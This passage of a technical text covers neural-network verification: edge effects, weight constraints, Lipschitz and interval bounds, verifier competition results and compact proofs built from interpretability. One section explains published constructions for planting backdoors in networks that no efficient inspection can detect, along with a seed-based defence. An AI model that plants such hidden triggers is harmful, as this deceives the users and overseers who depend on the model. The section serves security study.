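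Borders let a network detect absolute position. Most convolutions treat everything outside the image as zero. A filter that adds three neighbours turns $(1,1,1,1,1)$ into $(2,3,3,3,2)$, so the ends differ although the input is uniform. Each further layer with a filter of width 3 carries the effect one pixel inward, so after 16 layers it can reach every pixel in a 32-pixel-wide image. An ordinary shift also moves part of the image out of the frame.

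A movement that doesn't land on the pixel grid requires resampling, and then the order of movement and activation can matter. Shifting $(0,1,0,0)$ by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, and applying $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ then gives all zeros. Applying the activation first and then shifting gives $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0)$. Two half-pixel shifts give $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ rather than a one-pixel shift, so these movements don't form an exact symmetry group. On a square grid, quarter-turns are exact, but other rotations need interpolation.

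The claim "this classifier ignores translation" is usually false for every image and shift taken together, even if the network is convolutional. A proof has to specify which shifts are allowed, how edges are treated, and which images are covered, such as pictures of an object surrounded by a wide black margin.

### A network that breaks all three rules

The maximum network from the beginning,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

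computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which is monotone, convex and unchanged when the inputs swap places. Yet its first layer has negative weights, its last layer has a negative weight, and swapping the two columns of its first weight matrix does not just reorder the rows. It fails all three constraints and has all three properties.

The constraints are sufficient for the properties but, except in special cases such as single linear maps, not necessary. A negative weight in a network built without them therefore does not prove that the network is non-monotone or non-convex.

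Settling such a case requires examining the function. Gagneux and colleagues show that a ReLU network's convexity can be checked by comparing the slopes on the two sides of each boundary between neighbouring linear regions, using one pair of points per boundary. They use this to test small networks exactly, but large ones can have too many regions for this.

### Penalties, proofs after training, and when to constrain

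A softer method keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the output moves in the wrong direction at a training point. This leaves the network free to fit the data, but it checks the direction only at the training points. For example, the function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ rises from $x=0$ to $x=10$ and falls afterwards, but its penalty is zero if all the training inputs are below 10.

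In Tan's experiments, networks trained with penalties violated monotonicity, while constrained networks never did. This held even with dropout left on at inference, which some people do to estimate uncertainty. Dropout multiplies each hidden value by zero or a positive constant, so non-negative weights remain non-negative. A penalty applied to the full network does not guarantee that the randomly thinned networks are monotonic.

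A property can also be proved after training, without restricting the weights. Earlier work cited by Sartor and colleagues trains an ordinary network, then uses mixed-integer programming, an exact search over yes-or-no choices such as which ReLUs are on, to verify that the network is monotone. The search can be prohibitively slow, and every later change to the weights requires a new proof. A property guaranteed by a constraint on the weights still holds after retraining, as long as the training procedure keeps enforcing the constraint.

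Building a property in makes sense when the task requires it on every input, when people will retrain the model, or when proving it after training would be intractable. The designer should be confident that the true function has the property, though. If the true function falls by $d$ between two points as an input rises, every model constrained to be nondecreasing in that input is wrong by at least $d/2$ at one of those points, however much data it is trained on. Similarly, if the true function's value midway between two points exceeds the average of its values at those points by $d$, every convex model is wrong by at least $d/2$ at one of the three points.

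Proving a property after training is better than constraining the weights when the network already exists, when the property should hold only on part of the input space, or when the check is easy. For a single bilinear layer, computing one sum per input variable is enough to tell whether the output is monotone on a box, so a constraint would sacrifice accuracy for a guarantee that takes almost no computation to obtain. Proving afterwards is also better when the aim is to find out what ordinary training produced, because a constrained network has the property whether or not the data support it.

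## Bounding networks that have no usable formula

Most trained networks have ReLU, softmax or gated layers and no weight constraints that guarantee a property. Their weights still give sound bounds on the output. How tight these bounds are depends mainly on the size of the input domain and the amount of computation used.

### Bounding a network that always outputs zero

The network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

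has two hidden neurons that compute the same number, so its output is 0 for every $x$. A method can prove this only if it keeps track of the fact that the neurons are equal. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1.

The cheapest method multiplies the norms of the layers. The norm $\|A\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Hence

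$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\|A_L\|\cdots\|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|\,\|x-y\|.$$

The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over the domain. In the example, the first matrix has entries 1 and 1, the second has entries 1 and −1, and both have norm $\sqrt2$. The product is therefore 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The first matrix's outputs all lie along $(1,1)$, which the second matrix maps to 0, but the norms do not depend on how these directions line up. The looseness multiplies across layers, so if each of ten layers is loose by a factor of 1.5, the product is loose by a factor of about 58.

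Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. If each entry of $z$ lies within $r$ of a centre $c$, then each entry of $Az+b$ lies within $|A|r$ of $Ac+b$, where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer's input. In the example, both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1.

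Zonotopes keep some of the relations that intervals lose, by writing each value as a sum of shared unknowns. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives the example

$$x_1=1-\tfrac12\epsilon_1-\tfrac12\epsilon_3,\qquad x_2=1+\tfrac12\epsilon_1+\tfrac12\epsilon_2,$$

where each $\epsilon$ can be anything between −1 and 1. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from 0 to 2, so intervals put their sum between 0 and 4. But $\epsilon_1$ cancels in the sum, which leaves a range of 1 to 3.

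Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

A neuron whose input cannot change sign is exactly linear, so it needs no relaxation. Substituting these lines from the output back to the input gives one linear function above the network and one below it, and the extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to find. In the example, the upper line is $\tfrac12(x+1)-\alpha x$. Setting $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ gives only $f\le1$, but $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $f\le\tfrac12$, so verifiers tune the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

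Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem. For $x\ge0$ both neurons equal $x$, and for $x<0$ both are 0, so the output is 0 in each half. In a larger network, the program picks an undecided neuron and bounds the output once with it on and once with it off. It drops any case in which the bound proves the claim and splits the others again. Once it has fixed every neuron in a case, it has a linear program, which it can solve exactly. The search therefore always ends, but $n$ undecided neurons can produce $2^n$ cases.

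Semidefinite programs give tighter Lipschitz bounds than the norm product by considering several neurons together. When a neuron's input changes by $p$, its output changes by some $q$ between 0 and $p$, so $q(p-q)\ge0$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, search for non-negative multiples of these inequalities that add up to a bound. For the example, the search leads to the identity

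$$p^2-(q_1-q_2)^2=2q_1(p-q_1)+2q_2(p-q_2)+(p-q_1-q_2)^2.$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. These inequalities cannot give a bound of 0, because they allow one neuron to be on while its twin is off. The matrix in such a program has a row and a column for every neuron, so 10,000 neurons require 100 million entries. This limits the method to small networks unless the program exploits the network's layered structure.

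A Lipschitz bound can also cover just one region of inputs, where some ReLUs stay on or off throughout. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) computes such bounds by enclosing the neurons' values in zonotopes. It finds that the choice between zonotopes and boxes matters less as the region grows, and conjectures that this is because a large region leaves too many ReLUs undecided for either to be precise.

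### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A counterexample can be checked quickly, because once the on-off pattern of its neurons is known, the rest of the problem is a linear program. Finding a counterexample is hard because the search can encode 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, with clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$".

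Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set that turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses needs $c+2v$ hidden neurons, and an encoding of that size is easy to write down. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For the clause above, use the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, and let the second be

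$$\sum_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big].$$

Each term in this sum equals the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$, so the sum is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Four of the competing tools solved all 100 test formulas, which had at most 100 variables. These formulas are small by the standards of dedicated logic solvers, and NP-completeness concerns how solving time grows with formula size.

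The exact Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. The maximum cut problem from the earlier discussion of boxes gives a short proof. Take a graph, give each edge an arbitrary direction and its own input, and let $b_v\cdot x$ be the sum of the inputs on edges leaving vertex $v$ minus the sum on edges arriving there. The network

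$$f(x)=\sum_v|b_v\cdot x|$$

needs two ReLUs per vertex, because $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. It equals the maximum of $(\sum_vs_vb_v)\cdot x$ over all choices of signs $s_v=\pm1$. A maximum of linear functions is as steep as the longest of their slope vectors, and the entry for edge $ij$ is $\pm(s_i-s_j)$, which is $\pm2$ if the signs differ and 0 otherwise. The Lipschitz constant is therefore twice the square root of the largest cut.

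For a triangle this is $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, while the norm product is 6. A semidefinite program that replaces each sign with a unit vector gives 3. The exact value is hard to compute in general, but for networks of this family the semidefinite bound is easy to compute and never more than about 7% too high. This guarantee follows from a theorem about the maximum cut that Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995.

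### Attention and gated layers need a bounded domain

A norm product needs every activation function to have a limited slope, but the slopes of gated layers and dot-product attention have no limit. For example, the gated layer SwiGLU uses the activation function $\mathrm{swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. With one input and weights of 1, the layer computes $x^2/(1+e^{-x})$. For large $x$ this is nearly $x^2$, whose slope $2x$ grows without limit.

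For attention, take two positions that each hold a single number, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let all the weights be 1. The output at the first position is $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$, where $a$ is the attention proportion that position 1 gives itself. The two scores are $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, so

$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{x_1x_2-x_1^2}}.$$

At $x_1=0$ the two positions share the attention equally, and the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14x_2^2$. This is 25.5 when $x_2=10$ and about 2,500 when $x_2=100$, so no constant bounds the slope on all real inputs. Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant.

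On a ball of radius $r$ the slopes are finite, and layer normalisation confines its outputs to such a ball. But normalisation itself can have a steep slope, which approaches $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for vectors with almost no variance, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant added to the variance. GPT-2 uses $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, which gives 316. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 normalisations inside its 12 layers, and multiplying their worst slopes alone gives $10^{60}$. The resulting bound is valid but far too large to be useful. A useful bound would need a proof that the vectors being normalised never have such small variance, which requires a smaller domain.

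### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. Typical limits in 2026 ran from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. A deliberately simple entrant, which runs an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, produced 544 proofs. The second-place verifier, which two researchers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems.

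| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

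The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most ReLUs decided. One benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The bounds therefore depend on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself.

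Most of the properties are local, such as "the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* already observed in 2021 that most work concerned the robustness of image classifiers. The properties that cover a whole bounded input space are for networks with few inputs. The controller certificates must hold at every state, but a state has at most six numbers. In another benchmark, the properties cover a whole square, and the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The winner settled all 32 of its problems.

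Timeouts are common even for networks trained to be easy to verify. The competition report gives results for six such image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks. The network with the highest rate has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy would be 74.6% if every image that timed out were robust.

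The transformers in the table are tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which rescales by fixed numbers once training is over. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that its proofs are correct, because the benchmark's organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false claims of proof would mostly go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

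The competition's text benchmark verifies a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, not a language model. A separate model first turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, which is the classifier's input. The domain is a box around the vectors of a sentence's paraphrases. Of the 1,080 claims, 418 were true and 662 were false, but a point in the box that makes a claim false may not correspond to any sentence.

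### Exact statements about parts of a network

Some claims about part of a network can be proved for every input without computing a bound. Suppose the first layer computes $\sigma(Wx+b)$ and no later layer takes $x$ as a direct input. Then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ to $x$ leaves the output unchanged, for every input and every activation function. If the layer has 784 inputs and 100 neurons, there are at least 684 linearly independent choices of $v$.

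For an attention head, the OV table $C$ supports exact statements that are conditional on the attention proportions. Suppose the head gives token $t$ a proportion $a$, and compare $t$ with a rival token $c$. Let $g=C_{t,t}-C_{c,t}$ be the advantage that $t$ gets from the head attending to it, and let $m$ be the largest value of $C_{c,s}-C_{t,s}$ over all tokens $s$. The head then favours $t$ over $c$ by at least

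$$a\,g-(1-a)\,m.$$

With $g=6$ and $m=2$, this is positive whenever $a$ exceeds one quarter. The head therefore copies $t$ in preference to $c$ on every prompt where it puts more than a quarter of its attention on $t$, but the OV table does not determine which prompts those are. In deeper models, this result covers only the part of the vector that comes directly from the token, since earlier layers also add to the vector.

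*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) compared such readings with behaviour in the smallest version of GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The paper took the vector for each name after the first layer, passed it through a head's output-value matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For the three heads that mattered most, it was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. In actual prompts, these three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The copying reading therefore accurately described what the heads do with a name they attend to, but not how much they attend to it.

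McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined a head with the opposite effect, which lowers the score of a token that already appears in the text. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten its matrices suppress most. "This head suppresses whatever it attends to" is therefore a good summary, but by this measure it is not true of every token. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on sampled text remained.

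### Backdoors that no efficient analysis can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoored networks are indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even to someone who has all the weights. Their first construction gives a weaker guarantee but works for any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Someone who can only run the network cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. This assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. Someone who can read the weights might notice the checking circuit, but still could not produce a trigger.

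The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the weights. It uses networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, in which training adjusts only the output layer. Each neuron computes $\cos(2\pi(w\cdot x+b))$, and an honest trainer draws its weight vector $w$ from a Gaussian distribution. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws weights that look Gaussian, except that $w\cdot s$ is always close to a half-integer such as $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac32$. Anyone who knows $s$ can then change the classifier's answer on any input by adding $s$ to it. This shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of every neuron and therefore of the output.

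Detecting the difference means distinguishing these weights from truly Gaussian ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can solve. A similar construction for random ReLU neurons relies on the assumed hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a hidden direction with few nonzero entries in noisy data.

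Every fast and sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify networks in this family against perturbations as large as $s$, including networks that nobody has tampered with. A sound verifier can never certify a backdoored network at that size, because $s$ changes the network's answer. If a fast and sound verifier could certify a noticeable share of the honest networks, running it would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out.

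Tensor similarity detected a planted backdoor by comparing a network with an earlier, clean version. Here there is no clean version, because the backdoor is in the random weights before training starts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also note that ordinary networks do not seem to allow a similarity measure that needs no data, ignores weight changes that preserve the function, and is practical to compute.

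The theorem does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, and it requires a dishonest trainer. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the idea to deep networks, but they assume that honest developers also apply strong cryptographic obfuscation to their networks before release. For networks with random neurons, one defence is to require the trainer to derive the hidden weights from a public random seed. Anyone can then regenerate the weights and check that they match, so the trainer cannot choose weights that fit a secret vector.

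## Proving accuracy from a reverse-engineered algorithm

General-purpose verifiers treat every ReLU network the same way, whatever it has learned to do. Someone who knows which algorithm a network uses can sometimes prove more with less computation, because they can tell which inputs can share a single check. Gross and colleagues call such a proof a compact proof and use it to give lower bounds on accuracy.

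A compact proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, for any weights of that architecture. The human explanation guides how the program groups inputs and which quantities it tracks exactly, but the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If the explanation is false, the program returns a low number, which is still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

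Gross and colleagues judge an explanation of a model by how many arithmetic operations the proof takes and how close the proven bound comes to the true accuracy. Both measures are necessary because a program that always returns a bound of 0 has the shortest proof and running the model on every input gives the tightest bound, but neither explains how the model works.

### Merging sequences that contain many different numbers

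The test case is a set of 151 attention models that use vectors of 32 entries and output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Checking every input by brute force takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the true average accuracy, 0.9992.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the model is a single attention head plus a direct path. Take a sequence with largest number $m$, last number $q$ and two other numbers $s$ and $s'$. Leaving positions aside, a rival answer beats $m$ only if a sum with one term per position is positive, and this sum satisfies

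$$h(m)+h(s)+h(s')+h(q)=\tfrac12\big[h(m)+2h(s)+h(q)\big]+\tfrac12\big[h(m)+2h(s')+h(q)\big].$$

The brackets are the sums for the sequences $m,s,s,q$ and $m,s',s',q$. If both are negative, the original sum is negative too. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The position tables add small terms that depend on the order of the numbers, so the program assumes the worst-case order.

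The cubic proof is named for the $64^3$ combinations of largest, last and third number. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and its average bound is 0.953. This is 4.6 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy because some sequences that the model gets right have simplified versions that fail in their worst order.

The cubic proof saves more computation over brute force as the sequence gets longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy. For five and ten numbers, it guaranteed at least 94.1% and 91.4%.

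The program counts only sequences that the model provably answers correctly, so the proof holds for every sequence in an explicit set, not just on average. The same calculation therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy for any other distribution over the sequences.

### Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values

To check fewer than $64^3$ combinations, the program has to stop examining the third number individually. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means setting the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out to zero or to their average and checking that the network still works. A pessimal ablation instead sets those parts to the allowed values that are worst for the claim, so if the network still works, it will also work with the real values.

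Some typical figures from the model that Gross and colleagues examine most closely show how this gives a bound. When the head attends to the largest number, the right answer usually gains at least 7 on every rival. When it attends to another number, a rival can gain about 43. If the largest number gets a share $a$ of the attention, and the other tables are ignored for now, the right answer wins whenever

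$$7a-43(1-a)>0,$$

which means $a>0.86$.

Suppose the largest number exceeds every smaller number in the sequence by at least $g$. Attention scores rise by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so even with three smaller numbers, the largest receives at least $1/(1+3e^{-1.24g})$ of the attention. This is 0.54 for $g=1$, 0.80 for $g=2$ and 0.93 for $g=3$. A gap of 3 is therefore enough, whatever the smaller numbers are.

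The argument is sound but loose because it combines two worst cases that may never occur together. The largest allowed competitor receives the most attention, but the one that harms the output most may be a small number that receives almost none.

About $((65-g)/64)^4$ of all sequences have a lead of at least $g$, which is 88% for $g=3$. The program must also allow for the direct path and the position tables, so it requires a larger lead. The average bound of 0.702 is about what a required lead of six or seven would give.

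A separate search finds the lead to use in each case, and the proof only has to check it. The obvious search takes longer than brute force, but Gross and colleagues don't count that time towards the length of the proof, so a compact proof is quick to check but may take a long time to find.

As with intervals, further slack arises when the program separately minimises two quantities that depend on the same variable. To reduce this slack, the program averages the first quantity over the variable that matters little, moves the average into the second quantity, and bounds only the small remainder separately. Without this step, the average bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

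Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on each model. These are the main ones:

| What the program does | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Checks sequences with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Replaces the third number by the worst case | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Also simplifies the attention table | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
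| Simplifies the direct path instead | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
| Simplifies both | $2^{21}$ | 0.610 |
| Simplifies the attention table without multiplying its matrices | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |
| Simplifies the direct path and bounds the rest by a norm | $2^{21}$ | 0.000003 |

The last bound amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the ones that repeat one number four times, such as 9, 9, 9, 9, because the program computes those exactly. For all others, the norm bound on the direct path presumably exceeds the advantage the head gives the right answer.

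The simplifications in the lower rows save almost no computation, because the program still has to multiply out the OV table, which determines what the head copies. Gross and colleagues found no faster way to do this and suggest that this reflects a gap in the explanation. The table has 64 rows but passes through vectors of 32 entries, so it cannot be an exact copying table, and nobody has explained in detail why its diagonal entries are still the largest.

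### How small leftovers become a vacuous bound

The attention table is a product of four matrices. Its largest singular value, the norm used in the last section, averages about 7,800 across the models, and the next largest averages about 13. The table is therefore very close to rank one, with every row nearly a multiple of a single row. This matches the explanation that the score depends on the number being attended to and hardly at all on the last number.

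The program can compute the simple part exactly and bound the rest. In the model examined most closely, the rest is a product of four matrices that look like noise. This product can shift attention from one number towards another by at most the largest difference between two entries in one of its rows. Bounds on this difference depend heavily on how much multiplication the program does. The last column converts each bound into steps of the input number, at 1.24 per step after the model's scaling by $\sqrt{32}$.

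| How the program treats the leftover | Largest difference | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplies some and bounds row differences | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Takes the norm of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiplies the norms of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bounds row differences with no multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiplies the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

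The row-difference bound uses the inequality

$$(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\le\sum_k|A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}(B_{ki}-B_{kj}),$$

which replaces each term by its worst case. Repeating it across several matrices discards more cancellation each time.

The true leftover can never shift attention by more than a third of a step, which hardly matters. But a program that uses only the bound of 97 must allow for a shift of 14 steps, which raises the required lead from 3 to 17. Only about 32% of sequences have such a lead. The proofs that bound the attention table in this way certify an accuracy of 0.316 on average, so this rough calculation seems to account for most of the loss. With a bound of 2,732, the program cannot rule out that the head attends to 0 instead of 63, so it can certify almost nothing.

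Like the norm products in the last section, the methods that avoid multiplying the matrices ignore how the matrices' directions line up. The explanation of the algorithm doesn't show why the worst alignment doesn't occur, so ruling it out requires multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't compound across layers. If they are right, better interpretability work would not remove the problem, and the problem would get worse with depth.

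They find that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when the proof length is fixed. Models whose attention tables were closer to rank one got better bounds, and for one kind of proof this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds between models. The pattern reverses across different kinds of proof, because proofs that use more of the explanation also discard more detail.

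### Networks that learned to combine reorderings

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a different task and to networks with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The task uses the group $S_5$, which consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $x$ and $y$, and must name the one that results from applying $y$ and then $x$. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

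The main mechanism they found uses five numbers $a_1,\dots,a_5$, which training chooses, and one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of objects. In its idealised form, it gives a candidate answer $z$ the score

$$K-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{x^{-1}(z(j))}-a_{y(j)}\big),$$

where $K$ is a constant and $z(j)$ is the place to which $z$ moves object $j$. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}(z(j))=y(j)$, so every term is zero. Any other $z$ pairs up the same five numbers differently. If the five numbers are distinct, at least one difference is then positive and the score is lower.

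Changing the order of the sum shows that the score depends only on the combined reordering $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. The gap in score between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. For this mechanism alone, the gap is the smallest difference between any two of the five numbers. Trained networks combine several mechanisms of this kind with a simpler one that tracks whether a reordering is even or odd.

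The program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network from the explanation and checks that this network has the claimed structure exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the gap $M$.
3. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how much the differences in weights between the real and idealised networks can reduce that gap.
4. It counts the pairs for which this bound is smaller than $M$, since the real network must be right on all of them.

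Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The accuracy bound was near 100% for about half of them (at least 95% for 45 networks) and 0% for most of the rest. Checking the bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. The results split so sharply because $M$ is the same for every pair, so once the error bound exceeds $M$, the proof fails for nearly all pairs at once.

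Inspection showed that 45 of the networks differ from the explanation. In some, the five numbers are not the same across neurons. In others, neurons are missing for some of the 25 pairs. The bounds for the other 55 networks averaged 91.7%. Since the average over all 100 was 50.4%, the bounds for the 45 were practically all zero. For two other groups, $S_4$ and $A_5$, 48% and 78% of the networks differed from the explanation.

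The program does worse on training loss, which also depends on how confident the network is in its answers. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of converting their accuracy proofs into bounds on the loss, and neither gave a meaningful result.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a rival explanation of the same networks, based on the observation that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on certain sets of reorderings called cosets. For example, all the reorderings that move the first object to the second place form a coset. Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a program too. The program replaced the weights with their averages over the cosets and assumed the worst values for everything the explanation did not specify. The resulting accuracy bound was 0% for all 100 networks.

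Wu and colleagues confirm that the neurons do have the coset property. They also confirm an earlier observation by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the reorderings combine. They prove that a set of weights has both properties exactly when it has the form their explanation requires. Neither earlier account determines how the neurons work together, which the proof of accuracy requires.

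A vacuous bound can therefore mean that the explanation is false or incomplete, that the program makes a needlessly pessimistic assumption, or that no short proof exists. Wu and colleagues add that turning an informal explanation into a program is itself an informal step, so a proof can also fail because the translation is poor. A vacuous bound doesn't measure the network's actual performance, since their networks averaged 100% accuracy while the coset program returned a bound of 0%.

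A tight bound that takes much less computation than brute force is stronger evidence for an explanation, because it shows that the real network stays close enough to the simplified one to give the same answers on the counted inputs. Experiments that alter the network may not distinguish explanations as well. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by swapping the two sets of input weights, flipping signs, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, and adding noise. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the coset account cannot be true because 53 is prime and the group has only trivial subgroups. Every change moved performance in the same direction as it had for Stander and colleagues.

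In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the dispute over these networks to argue that the field needs explicit criteria for choosing between explanations. They describe the two earlier accounts as mutually inconsistent, a stronger claim than the finding that each is partly right. They consider compact proofs promising because they account for many qualities of a good explanation at once. Jaburi also co-wrote the group-network paper.

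### Modular addition and the limits on scale

For modular addition, Wu and colleagues summarise work by Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross (2024). Its explanation is that the hidden layer approximates an integral. The network represents each number $n$ by angles $2\pi kn/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the angles of the two inputs and a candidate answer, then

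$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(z+2\phi)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(x+\phi)+\cos(y+\phi)\big)\,d\phi$$

is proportional to $|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}|\cos(x+y-z)$, which is largest when $z=x+y$. Each neuron supplies the value at one phase $\phi$, and the output layer adds them up.

Bounding the network's error then means bounding the gap between a sum and an integral for all inputs at once. Yip and colleagues compute such bounds in linear time. With 24 evenly spaced phases, for example, the gap is at most 2% of the integral's peak for every $x$, $y$ and $z$. That bound would be too loose for a network with a single $k$, because modulo 113 the second-best answer scores only 0.15% below the best when $k=1$. Using several values of $k$ helps because the close competing answers are different for each. It also covers pairs for which $\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}$ is almost zero.

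All of these proofs cover networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer, trained on tasks with an exact mathematical description. Gross and colleagues call scaling to larger models an open question and name layer normalisation, ordinary layers and more complex tasks as the next steps. They think the difficulty is mostly in finding accurate explanations of large models. Unexplained error that compounds is a separate obstacle, because it appears even in a one-layer model that they understand well.

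### Estimates that hold typically

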